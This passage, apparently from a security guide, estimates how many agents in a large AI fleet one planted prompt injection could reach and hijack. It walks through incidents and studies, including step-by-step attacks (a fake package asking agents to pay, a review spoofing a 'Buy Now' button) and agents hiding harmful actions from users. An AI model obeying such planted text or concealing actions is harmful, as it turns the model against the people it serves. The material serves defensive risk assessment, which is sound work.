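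It also helps to draw up the inventory outside any one supplier's system. In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026), Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, says that AWS can give an agent its own identity, restrict its access and record its actions. But she says large companies also run agents on other clouds and in other firms' software, and need to govern them all as one environment, a problem she doesn't think the industry has fully solved. She adds that where one provider supplies the infrastructure, the software that runs the agents and the security controls, customers need their own ways to test the controls. Otherwise a single fault at the provider could let an attacker in and also stop the controls from detecting the attack.

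AWS has since begun to address the shared-role problem. At re:Invent in December 2026, it announced IAM for Agents, which gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials, as ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, has also written that an agent working for an employee should have at most that employee's permissions, and he expects many jobs to need fewer. If the shopping company followed both ideas, the 5,000 in its execution-role row could fall to 1. It would have to narrow the permissions too, because separating the agents into 20,000 identities would add no safety if each identity could still control every other agent. Neither change would affect the rows for the models, the marketplace or the update channel.

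### Captured tools and stolen keys

In July 2025 an attacker inserted a malicious instruction into Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant installed as an extension to the editor VS Code. The instruction was to delete the user's files and disrupt cloud systems. AWS disclosed this in a security bulletin as an "unapproved code modification", according to PointGuard AI's *Clean to Factory State* (2025).

*Amazon Q*, by the newsletter writer mrdecentralize, reports that the extension had more than 964,000 installations and that the altered version was available for seven days. After researchers reported the altered version on 23 July, AWS withdrew it, revoked credentials and released a clean version. AWS investigated and found no affected customer systems.

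The attacker used an ordinary supply-chain attack, tampering with software before it reached its users, to plant a prompt written in plain English for the assistant to carry out. Programmers faced supply-chain attacks long before AI agents, but a security team that inspects updates for malicious code could easily have overlooked this prompt, because it contained none in the usual sense.

The figure of 964,000 counts installations of the extension. Some of those users will not have fetched the altered version within the week, so probably fewer were exposed, and none are known to have been harmed. According to mrdecentralize, the prompt failed because of a syntax error. If that's right, the absence of known harm doesn't show that the assistant would have refused the instruction or that the company's checks would have stopped it. A more careful attacker with the same access could have caused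 harm.

Attackers can also reach many agents through a shared tool server. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which a server sends the agent a description of each tool it offers. The agent's model reads these descriptions, so an attacker who can edit them can put instructions in front of every agent that connects. In August 2026 somebody tried this on a decoy server that AWS runs to observe attackers (Computertrends, *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty*, 2026). The attacker used false descriptions to tell agents to send their credentials to an outside server, write ransomware or ignore their safety rules, and to hide the message from the user.

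This was an attempted prompt injection, but the attacker never registered the descriptions on the server and no agent loaded them. AWS thinks it was probably a test. The incident shows that somebody is working on the method, but not how often it succeeds. Attacks on AI software in general have grown quickly. AWS's decoys recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in widely used AI software in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third.

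A prompt injection can help an attacker exploit ordinary flaws in agent software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reports that researchers at the security company BeyondTrust found two such flaws in AWS's software development kit for AgentCore. The kit includes a function that installs software packages in the agent's sandbox. An attacker who could influence a package's name could hide a command in it, run the command in the sandbox and read the credentials attached there. The name might come from a user, a file in an untrusted code repository or a page the agent had read.

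AWS fixed the first flaw in version 1.6.1, BeyondTrust found a way around the fix, and AWS fixed that in version 1.18.1. The engineer should record exact versions, because an inventory that listed only "AgentCore kit, patched" would have been misleading between those two releases. The count for this row also has to allow for the conditions of the attack, since an agent was at risk of losing credentials only if it ran a vulnerable version, let outside text influence the package name, and had a custom code interpreter with a role attached.

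The clearest case of attackers taking shared credentials did not involve prompt injection. From 3 October to 5 November 2026, attackers used AI agents running on the open-source tool Artex to steal API keys from AI applications that were open to the internet. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that Amazon uncovered the campaign when some of those agents sent requests, along with records of their work, to its decoys. The records listed hundreds of targets. Amazon stresses that the attackers did not necessarily breach all of them, so the number harmed is unknown. The attackers pooled the working keys and used them to pay for the model calls that powered further theft.

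Many of the targets were gateways, programs that pass requests from a company's applications to models. A gateway is easy to leave out of an inventory because it is neither a model nor a tool. If the shopping company routes both its models through one gateway, all 20,000 agents share it. Stealing a model key from the gateway lets an attacker run up the company's bill but not give orders to the agents. An attacker who took over the gateway itself could, without planting a page, rewrite what every agent's model receives and returns.

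### Content that many agents read

Companies tend to recognize websites and emails as outside content, but they can overlook their own logs. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) describes an attack on users of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, which Tenet Security demonstrated at the DEF CON conference in August 2026. The attacker sends a website a malicious request that contains instructions. Cloudflare's firewall blocks the request and copies it word for word into the log of blocked requests. When an analyst at the targeted company asks an agent to review that log, the agent reads the instructions, redirects the company's web traffic and email to the attacker, and reports the problem as solved. The attack worked in nine out of ten attempts against the coding agent Claude Code in Cloudflare's recommended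 setup.

This is a prompt injection that could affect many companies. Cloudflare serves 42% of Fortune 500 companies, and Datadog, a monitoring service that Tenet attacked in a similar way, runs in 48% of them. Tenet concludes that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable, but half is better read as an upper limit, because the percentages count all customers of the two services, and a customer is at risk only if it also has an agent that reads the records and has permission to act on them. Each company has its own log, so the attacker must send the request to each website separately, but can reuse the same request.

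A shared source can influence many agents without giving them any instruction. Wang and Saxena warn that builders of trading agents copy a few published designs with the same models and news feeds. The most popular academic design has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, although a star is a bookmark and doesn't show that anyone trades with the code. The broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 agent-run trading accounts by September 2026. An inventory would have to show how many of those separately owned accounts depend on the same model or feed.

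Wang and Saxena gave three models from different developers shares in a company, then showed them a fake headline. All three sold all their shares. They did the same when shown the fake press release that, in 2000, cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. In a simulated market with 400 agents that decided as these models had, one fake headline caused a crash in every run, because each agent sold everything in a single order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle.

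By the definition used for the shopping fleet, this isn't a prompt injection, because a headline that reports a false event doesn't tell the agent to do anything. A filter that looks for hidden instructions would therefore find none. Using several models wouldn't have helped either, at least with these headlines. If a company split its agents across all three models, its inventory would have three model rows, but the attacker would still reach the agents in all three through the news feed they share, which has its own row.

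An agent could protect itself by recording where a report came from and checking it against a second source before acting. None of the 15 papers describes a design that does both. A second source helps only if it is independent of the first, because a news site that republishes the same agency's headlines would confirm the fake one. The shopping agents have the same problem when they compare a product page with a review site that copies the seller's text.

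## Estimate how many agents will read a planted text

All 20,000 shopping agents use the marketplace, but only some will open a particular page before somebody takes it down. That share is the reach, R. The inventory gives an upper limit on R for each shared source, and the company's own records can often narrow the estimate.

### Rate multiplied by time

The simplest estimate is the rate at which agents read the text multiplied by the time it stays up. Suppose 1,000 agents an hour open the planted product page, and the marketplace removes it after 6 hours. Then 6,000 agents have read it, which is 30% of the fleet.

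This is right only if every visit comes from a different agent. An agent comparing prices may open the same page several times, and a log of page requests counts each visit. The error grows the longer the page stays up. After 24 hours the product is 24,000 readers, which is more than the 20,000 agents in the fleet.

A better estimate allows for returning agents. If each of V visits is equally likely to come from any of the N agents, the chance that a given agent makes none of them is about e^(−V/N), so

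R ≈ 1 − e^(−V/N)

With 6,000 visits, this gives 25.9%, or about 5,200 agents. Real visits are less evenly spread. If the page sells headphones and only 4,000 customers are looking for them, the 6,000 visits come from about 3,100 agents, and R can't rise above 20% however long the page stays up.

| Time the page stays up | Visits | Simple product | All agents equally likely to visit | Only 4,000 agents ever visit |
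|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 5% | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| 6 hours | 6,000 | 30% | 25.9% | 15.5% |
| 24 hours | 24,000 | 120% | 69.9% | 20.0% |
| 72 hours | 72,000 | 360% | 97.3% | 20.0% |

The simple product is good enough while it stays below about 10%, unless a few agents make most of the visits. (Repeat visits still matter to the success share, because each reading gives the agent another chance to obey.)

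The company can get the rate from its record of which agent opened which page and when. For every page in last year's record, it counts the different agents that opened the page in any 6-hour period. It uses the highest count rather than the average because the attacker will choose a busy page. Even the highest count may be too low, since an attacker can attract more agents to a page. For example, a shopping agent that looks for the lowest price will open a page that offers the headphones at half price.

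The exposure period runs from when the text is posted until agents can no longer read any copy of it. If the price-search server keeps copies of product pages for a day, agents can keep reading the planted text for a day after the marketplace removes it.

### A visit is not always a reading

Some planted text never reaches the model. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) had his own AI system read a fake council page about bin collections that contained six hidden instructions. The system's text extractor dropped two of them, one in an HTML comment (a note in the page's source code that browsers don't display) and one in an image's description. The other four reached the model as ordinary text, including one in white letters on a white background. This was one person's test of one page, but extractors generally keep the words in a page and ignore the styling that hides them from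 people.

When a fleet shares one page-reading tool, the tool passes comments to every agent's model or to none. An engineer can test this by putting a harmless marker in each hiding place on a test page and checking which markers the model receives. The engineer has to repeat the test whenever the tool changes.

The choice of tool could greatly change how many of the injections now on the web reach the model. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) found about 70% of them in places that a browser never displays. On more than half of the affected pages, the instruction was in the HTTP headers, the technical lines that a server sends ahead of the page itself. A tool that discards headers and comments would have kept many of these injections from the model. But the company shouldn't multiply R by 30% for using such a tool, because an attacker who targets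 its agents in particular can put the instruction in the product description instead.

### How the text gets to the agents

Besides web pages, the security company Forcepoint lists PDFs, emails, résumés, product reviews and API responses (the data one program returns to another) as places where attackers hide instructions. These routes differ in how many agents they reach, what the attacker must do first, and how well the deployer can count the readers. The third column below is a judgement based on how each route works, not on measured prices.

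| Route | Agents that could read the text | What the attacker needs | What the deployer can count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass email | Those that read mail at an address the attacker has | A list of addresses and a way past spam filters | Messages that agents opened, if it keeps a record |
| A popular package's documentation | Coding agents that use the package | Control of the project's website, or an edit that its maintainers accept | Agents that use the package or open its documentation |
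| Search result | Those that search for the right words and open the page | A website, and work to raise its ranking | Searches and the results that agents opened |
| Product review | Those that consider the product | An account, and sometimes a purchase | Product pages that agents opened, but perhaps not the reviews on them |
| Shared tool's output | Every agent that calls the tool | Write access to the server, or a way to get text into its data | Every call and every response |

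Rate multiplied by time is a poor model for email, because the attacker sends the text to the agents instead of waiting for them to come. If all the shopping agents read their customers' mail for delivery notices, the attacker has addresses for 25% of the customers, and 80% of the messages get past the filters, then R is 20%, and perhaps most of those agents read the text within hours. A marketplace also can't end the attack by deleting one page, because every mailbox has its own copy. Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, shows in a laboratory test that hidden text in an email can take over a model that summarises mail. The test used a single summariser with no safeguards, so it is evidence that the route works, but it doesn't show how many deployed agents the text would reach.

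Text planted in the documentation for a popular package (ready-made code that programmers install) could reach much of a coding fleet but almost none of a shopping fleet. Planting text there is also hard. An attacker can instead invent a package and write its documentation, but then has to get agents to find it, which makes this a search-result attack.

For the shopping company, the worst place for a planted text is probably a shared tool that passes on text from strangers, because an attacker can reach many agents with little effort. Suppose the price-search server returns product titles exactly as sellers wrote them. A seller who puts an instruction in a headphone title reaches every agent that searches for headphones, including those that never open the product page. The company's record of page visits would miss most of these agents, so the company also has to search the tool's responses.

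### Injections on the live web

Several groups have searched the public web for planted instructions. In April 2026, Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots that each cover 2–3 billion web pages. Google's researchers searched for common phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most of the raw matches came from articles about prompt injection, so the researchers had Google's Gemini model judge whether each match was out of place on its page, then checked the remaining matches by hand.

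Most of what remained was mild. Site owners told AI assistants to change their tone, add context to a summary, recommend a business or go away. A few tried to steal data or delete the user's files, but Google thought these attempts were unlikely to work. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the starting number, so a company can't use the percentage to estimate how likely its agents are to encounter one.

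Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 crawl for 3,963 known phrases and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight in a million. The rate was lower on the 10,000 most popular sites and rose sharply beyond the top 100,000, so most agents would not encounter most injections. Shopping sites were among the exceptions, with elevated rates even at some of the more popular ranks.

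Two more search tools brought the total to 15,387 injections. More than half were meant to spoil the model's output, for example by asking for random numbers. Many others were instructions not to reuse the content or attempts to expose automated visitors. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets. In the Common Crawl part, site operators had planted 81% of the injections on their own sites, and another 18% were in content that other people had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements. The injection from the shopping company's attacker would belong to this second group.

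None of this is an estimate of R, the share of a company's agents that meet the same injection. The company could use the eight in a million to guess how often its agents will meet injections in general. But if a seller plants an instruction on the marketplace's busiest page, many of those agents could read it, however rare other injections are.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes what Forcepoint's researchers found on live sites, also in April 2026. One text gives an agent step-by-step instructions to send $5,000 through PayPal, which the shopping company's payment service would refuse. Others tell the agent to provide an API key, delete what may be a backup folder, or write a poem about corn. Sewani finds the same templates on several domains and says this suggests "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation".

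That inference is weak. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the injections they found. But the most common template, which appeared on 373 hosts, asks for random numbers, and people can copy a line like that from a blog post without sharing a tool or a plan. Searching for known phrases also tends to turn up similar texts.

Neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google likewise reported seeing mostly individual site owners running experiments or pranks, and few of the stronger methods that researchers had already published. This should carry considerable weight, because Google searched billions of pages for this kind of text and would probably have noticed if criminals had been using the public web to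 hijack agents on a large scale. No one has recorded an attack like the one that costs the shopping company $4 million. But this finding bears on how often such attacks happen, so a company that uses it has to include it as a separate probability instead of lowering R.

Some other cases look more deliberate. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, from March 2026, describes a page selling "military glasses" that contained 24 attempts to get an AI advertisement checker to approve it, hidden in different ways and written in several languages. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed checker. By August, criminals were developing tools for such attacks, according to Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

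### Small payments and longer exposure

The closest match to the shopping fleet's problem comes from Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which the security company published in July 2026. It describes two campaigns. In the first, the attacker asks agents for money:

1. The attacker publishes documentation for a fake Python package called requests-secure-v2 and fills the page with keywords to push it up the search results.
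2. A coding agent that is looking for the package, or for help with an error, opens the page.
3. Hidden text, repeated in the data that the page supplies to search engines, tells the agent that it can fix the error by buying a $3 licence key.
4. The agent pays by card or in cryptocurrency and gets a fake key.

Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each of which links to a site of this kind. This is more organised than a prank, but ten sites are not many.

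To test whether the text worked, Zscaler gave an agent a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models in a closed environment. The agent paid with four of them. A fleet that runs on one of those four models could pay far more often than 4 times in 26. There is no sign that an agent outside the test paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but only in larger amounts than the page asked for, and card payments wouldn't show up there.

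Amit Banker, a research director at Zscaler, told SC Media that the attackers may ask for only $1–5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. If he's right, the attackers accept less from each agent to keep the page up longer. Suppose customers who lose $200 complain quickly enough that the marketplace removes the page in 6 hours, while nobody looks into a $3 charge for three days. With visits spread evenly over the fleet, R rises from 26% to 97%. The per-agent limit has no effect on the $3 attack, but if every reader obeyed, the attackers would collect about $58,000 instead of about $1 million.

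In the second campaign, the attacker imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and hid instructions for models to rank the fake site first for searches such as "DeBank login". If the model behind a search service followed instructions like these, the service would send more agents to the page, increasing the instructions' reach.

Later scans found few injection attempts. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, found 7,959 sites that address AI agents in their headers, but only 30 injection attempts. The scan covered more than 217 million responses, according to IlSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI*. One of the scanned sites was a honeypot, a decoy run for research, which told agents to download a genuine security tool. A second scan by Andrews's company, Signals Corps, checked files that 113,457 sites provide for language models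 and found injection attempts in two. Comparing these counts with Google's 32% can't show a rise or a fall, because the scans looked in different places and counted different things.

### What the scans miss

Common Crawl contains no private mail, little social media and nothing behind a login. The owner of a malicious site can also show the instruction only to AI agents and give the archive's crawler a clean page. The researchers looked for known phrases, mostly in English, so they will have missed anything in unusual wording.

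These scans will also have missed most texts that were online only briefly. If a crawler visits a page once a month at a random time, it has less than a 1% chance of catching an instruction that is there for 6 hours. The injections found are therefore mostly long-lived, and the only good figures on how long such texts last come from this skewed sample. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the affected pages they had found. Of the pages with a copy from three months earlier, 93% already contained an injection then, and of those with a copy from a year earlier, 66% did. These figures probably overstate how long the planted product page would survive, because a marketplace has a reason to remove a fraudulent listing, while site owners have no reason to take down a notice they put on their own pages. It would still be rash to count on removal within 6 hours, since the altered version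 of Amazon's coding assistant was available for seven days.

The largest gap is in the data about agents. A scan of web pages doesn't record how many agents opened them or whether any obeyed the planted text. Deployers who keep logs can count how many of their own agents opened a page, and can get some idea of whether those agents obeyed from the actions that followed.

The shopping company has to base its estimate on its own records. It can measure the rate, but until it has handled a few real cases or run drills, it should state that the removal time is an assumption and give R for several values. If visits are spread evenly, R is 26% for 6 hours, 70% for a day, and 97% for three days. For the price-search server, which every agent calls many times a day, it should set R to 1.

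## Estimate how often one text works on many agents

Developers usually express an agent's resistance to injection as an attack success rate. Testers try many texts on the agent and count how many work, so if 10 of 1,000 work, the rate is 1%. This rate doesn't measure s, the share of the agents reading the planted page that obey it, because the testers tried many texts, mostly once each, while the shopping fleet's agents read one text thousands of times.

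A rate of 1% can come about in two very different ways. Every text might have a 1% chance of fooling any agent that reads it, so that each agent's obedience is a matter of luck. Or 99 texts in 100 might never work, while the remaining one works on every agent. A test that tries each text once can't tell these apart. For the fleet they look like this, if all 20,000 agents read the page and each can lose $200:

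| | Every text fools 1% of agents | 1% of texts fool every agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 1% | 1% |
| Agents that a typical text hijacks | About 200 | None |
| Agents that the worst text hijacks | About 200 | 20,000 |
| Average loss per text | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Loss from the worst text | About $40,000 | $4 million |
| Chance that two agents reading the same text both obey | 0.01% | 1% |

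The averages are equal only if the attacker picks a text at random. But an attacker can open a customer account, get a shopping agent and try texts on it before posting one. This doesn't help if all texts are equally weak. But if one text in 100 works on every agent, an attacker who tries 300 has a 95% chance of finding one, and the expected loss is about $3.8 million.

Real texts will fall somewhere between these extremes. Write s_t for the share of agents that obey text t, so that the reported success rate is the average of s_t over all the texts. If n agents read one text picked at random, the number that obey has a variance of

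n × average of s_t(1 − s_t) + n² × variance of s_t

The n term comes from chance in whether each agent is fooled, and the n² term comes from differences between texts, which matter far more in a large fleet. The standard deviation is about 14 agents if every text fools 1% of agents, but about 1,990 if 1% of texts fool every agent and the rest fool none.

So the company needs to know how much texts differ in their chance of working, and it can measure this by retrying texts that have worked once. If every text has a 1% chance of fooling any agent, only 1% of the retried texts will work again. If instead 1% of texts fool every agent and the rest fool none, all of the retried texts will work again.

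### Repeating attacks that had worked

The best data on this come from a public competition held by the security company Gray Swan AI. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. The sponsors included the UK's AI Security Institute and several of the companies whose models took part. There were 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools such as email, worked on code, or operated a computer by looking at the screen and moving the mouse. An attempt went like this:

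1. The organisers fixed the beginning of a conversation, in which a user had asked the agent for something harmless, such as a check for urgent emails.
2. The participant wrote a text into one place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as the body of a marketing email.
3. The agent read the text and carried on with its task, making tool calls as it saw fit.
4. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken a particular harmful action, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read, and a language model checked whether the agent's reply concealed this from the user. The attack had to pass both checks.

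In all, 8,648 attempts succeeded, or 3.2%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent also concealed the action. A gift card costs the shopping company $200 whether or not the agent mentions it to the customer, so these rates are too low for the company's estimate, even apart from the problem with using averages. Without the concealment requirement, the rate was about 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 1% and 3% for the more resistant models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

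Dziemian and colleagues then selected 2,679 successful attacks, taking up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, and reran them on all 13 models and two others. They left out scenarios that need images for models that can't process them. For each Claude and GPT model, at least half of the attacks that had worked on it worked again. For Claude Opus 4.5, a text that had worked once was therefore about 100 times as likely to work as an average attempt. This result is much closer to the right-hand column of the table than to the left.

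An attacker can probably do better than half. The rerun included attacks that had worked only by luck, and an attacker who tries each text ten times before posting it can discard those. For example, the instructions that Tenet Security hid in a firewall log worked on Claude Code in nine out of ten attempts.

The competition also produced a template that worked, with small changes of wording, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks that had nearly identical wording. The template comes from the largest group, which contained 63 texts, all from one participant, that present the agent's situation as a simulation the attacker controls. An attacker may therefore not need a new idea for each kind of task. The grouping left out failed attempts, so we can't use it to estimate how often the template failed.

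An attack's exact wording seems to matter more than its general type. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful strategy, imitating the model's own reasoning, worked in 4.3% of attempts, compared with 3.2% overall. A company that tests one example of each strategy could easily miss the text that works.

### How well these figures fit a real fleet

Participants knew far more than most attackers would. They could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which tool call it had to trigger. Someone who posts a product page doesn't know what each customer has asked for, though an attacker with a customer account can learn a good deal about the agent's tools. The organisers also asked developers to switch off the filters that normally check a model's inputs and outputs, and most of the models ran without their optional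 step-by-step reasoning. The lack of reasoning may have made them easier to hijack. On the rerun, 30% of the attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without it.

The reruns used the same conversations as the original attacks, so they measured how much a model's behaviour varies when nothing else changes. In a fleet with 20,000 customers, the requests, budgets and histories also vary. A text that depends on a detail of one customer's request could work every time for that customer and never for the others.

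Dziemian and colleagues also reran each attack only once on each model. If half of the attacks worked again, that could mean that each attack works half the time, or that half always work and the rest succeeded by luck the first time. The second case would be much better for an attacker, who could then find texts that nearly always work by testing carefully.

They describe the competition's success rates as an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to a single-turn attack, because participants had so much information. That is reasonable for attacks in general, but the shopping company can't use 8.5%, or any of the other rates, as an upper bound on s, because the rates include every failed draft and an attacker will not post those.

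### From one model to another

The shopping company runs 15,000 agents on model A and 5,000 on model B, so it also needs the transfer rate, which is the share of attacks successful on one model that also work on another. The competition's rerun measured this rate for every pair of models. The rate depends heavily on which model the attack first worked on.

The 44 attacks in the rerun that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked in 44–81% of trials on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest, worked in 25–64% of trials on other weak models, in 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Claude Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that text that gets past strong safety training exploits something basic about how models follow instructions, while attacks that work on weak models use simpler tricks that stronger models have learned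 to ignore.

Copying between participants may have inflated these rates. A participant who found a text that worked on one model could adapt it for another, so some of the attacks recorded against Claude Opus 4.5 may have first been written for other models. Their success on those models would be unsurprising.

A separate experiment, in which nobody could copy, found the same asymmetry. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, planted texts in copies of six popular websites, including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn. They wrote 35 texts by combining seven forms of persuasion, such as appeals to authority, with five known ways of manipulating language models. They paired each text with 18 ordinary tasks and ran all 630 combinations on each of six models. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked the planted button or link,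 which led to a site the attacker controlled. The success rate was 25% overall, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

| Attacks that had worked on | Lowest rate on another model | Highest rate on another model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Dziemian and colleagues) | 44% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Dziemian and colleagues) | 12% | 69% |
| GPT-5 (Korgul and colleagues) | 74% | 90% |
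| DeepSeek-R1 (Korgul and colleagues) | 26% | 54% |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 failed on the same combinations much more often than chance would produce. GPT-5 failed on 80 of the 630 combinations and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 128. If their failures were independent, both would fail on about 16. The transfer rates imply that both failed on 72.

The wording explains only part of this. Korgul and colleagues fixed where the planted text appeared in each task and whether it used a button or a link, and 77 of the 80 successes on GPT-5 used a button. Some pages may have been easy to attack with almost any text. In a further test on the copy of LinkedIn, texts in the "About" section of a profile worked more than half the time, while texts in a random post worked in 4% of runs or fewer. The distinction between wording and placement matters less for a fleet, because every agent meets the planted text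 in the same place on the same page.

The injections also succeeded more often when they mentioned what the user had asked for. For two of the tasks, Korgul and colleagues changed up to a fifth of the text to include such information, for example the details of a calendar event. The average success rate across the six models rose from 3.3% to 18.6% for one task and from 6.7% to 16.7% for the other. They caution that the sample is small, but the result is worrying for the shopping company, because anyone who posts a page about headphones can safely assume that most of the agents reading it are shopping for headphones.

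Korgul and colleagues ran the full set of tests only once, with the models' randomness set to the minimum. When they repeated 120 of the runs three times, the overall success rate changed by less than three percentage points. This shows that the rate is stable, but the individual texts that worked could still have differed between runs.

In both experiments, a text that worked on the most resistant model usually also worked on less resistant ones. If model A is the more resistant of the company's two models, a text that works on it will probably also work on the 5,000 agents that run model B. A text developed on model B might not work on model A. In Zscaler's test, only four of 26 models paid when they read the same page. The company should not assume that an attacker will start with the less resistant model, particularly when the more resistant one runs three quarters of the fleet.

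### Text disguised as data

Some planted texts contain no instruction, so a low success rate for instructions says little about them. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, studied texts that imitate information the agent trusts, such as the sender of an email or the label on a button. They call this agent data injection. It would work on a shopping agent as follows:

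1. The agent's page-reading tool turns the product page into a list and numbers every item on it. The "Buy Now" button might be number 3.
2. The attacker posts a review containing a line that looks like another item on the list, a "Read More" button that is also number 3.
3. The customer asks the agent to summarise the reviews. The agent's model takes the line in the review for a real button and decides to click on it to see more.
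4. The agent's software looks up number 3 and clicks on "Buy Now".

Defences that look for disobedience tend to miss the attack because the agent never abandons the customer's task. Choi and colleagues got the attack to work on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source agent Nanobrowser. Claude in Chrome asked the user for permission before clicking, but didn't specify which button it would click.

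They also tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in isolation. The models accepted false data in 31–43% of cases when it came in JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, and in 33–100% of cases when it came as a web page. Two models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, accepted it in every web case, so every web page that fooled one also fooled the other. For the other models, Choi and colleagues give only a separate rate for each. We can tell from these rates that the method works on all the models, but not how often the same text works on more than one.

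To estimate s, it is most useful to compare how the same agent responds to planted instructions and to false data. In a simulated workplace with email, banking and travel tools, an agent running on GPT-5.2 obeyed 0.2% of 935 planted instructions but fell for 49.1% of 108 texts that imitated trusted data. A company that tested only instructions would have estimated a success rate of about one in 500, when an attacker using false data could have expected about one in two.

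Data injection also depends on the software around the model, which all the agents in a fleet share. The page reader gives the "Buy Now" button the same number for every agent if the marketplace shows them all the same page, so one review could contain the right number for all 20,000. The attack failed on OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, which labels the items on a page with random codes that an attacker can't predict. When Choi and colleagues added such codes to web pages in their own tests, no attack with a missing or wrong code succeeded, but attacks with the right code succeeded 60–100% of the time. If the codes differ between sessions, a text with a fixed code can match very few agents' codes.

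The attacker has to know how the agent formats its data. This is easy to find out if the software runs on the attacker's own computer. The researchers had to get the model to reveal formats that exist only on the model provider's servers. According to The Hacker News, a provider's large and small models tend to share a format, so an attacker can get it from whichever is easier to trick. The Hacker News also says there are no public reports of criminals using data injection.

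### Results for newer models

Nearly all the models in these experiments came out in 2025, and a company choosing a model now will want more recent figures. Most of those published later in 2026 don't measure how often one text works on many agents, because the attacker writes a new text for each test.

In one example, from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan took 85 recordings of real agents at work and replayed each one on the model up to the point where an outsider could have planted an injection. Shade, an attacking model that Gray Swan trained for the purpose, then wrote one for that recording. The success rate is an average over the injections Shade wrote, so the company still has the problem shown in the table at the start of this section. Comparing models by this test is also risky, according to the report, because Shade trained against Claude models and may be better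 at attacking those.

*Climbing the Hill* (2026) also trained a model to write injections. The model was trained against one target, but its injections also succeeded against others, including GPT-6-Luna. This shows that skill at writing injections carries over from one model to another, which makes it easier to find a single text that works on many models, but it doesn't show that any single text does. The paper reports success in one attempt separately from success within ten, which matters because an attacker can try many times before posting an injection.

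*INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models, more than the competition did, on 56 attack scenarios in a total of 41,824 runs. It found that a substantial share of the attacks worked and that more capable models were not reliably more resistant. Models rarely refused an injection explicitly, so the shopping company shouldn't expect the agents that resist a planted page to warn it about the page.

However, *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) says that its injections wouldn't work on a real deployment without a redesign, because they refer to the tools and records of one simulated organisation. That should reassure a company whose agents are each set up differently. It should reassure a company less if it has deployed the same setup 20,000 times, because an attacker needs to redesign the text only once.

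### Mistakes that models share without an attacker

Models also make the same mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them. Engineers have studied this problem in ordinary software since the 1980s, when they hoped to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote on the output. This works best if the programs fail independently, but in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) explains Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which they don't because some inputs are hard for everyone. The chance that two programs fail on the same input is the product of their separate failure rates plus the covariance between them, which is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both.

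The same formula gives the last row of the table at the start of this section. For two identical agents that read one text, the covariance is the variance of s_t. If every text fools 1% of agents, the variance is zero and the chance that both agents obey is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%. That chance rises to 1% if 1% of texts fool every agent and the rest fool none, because the variance is then 0.99%.

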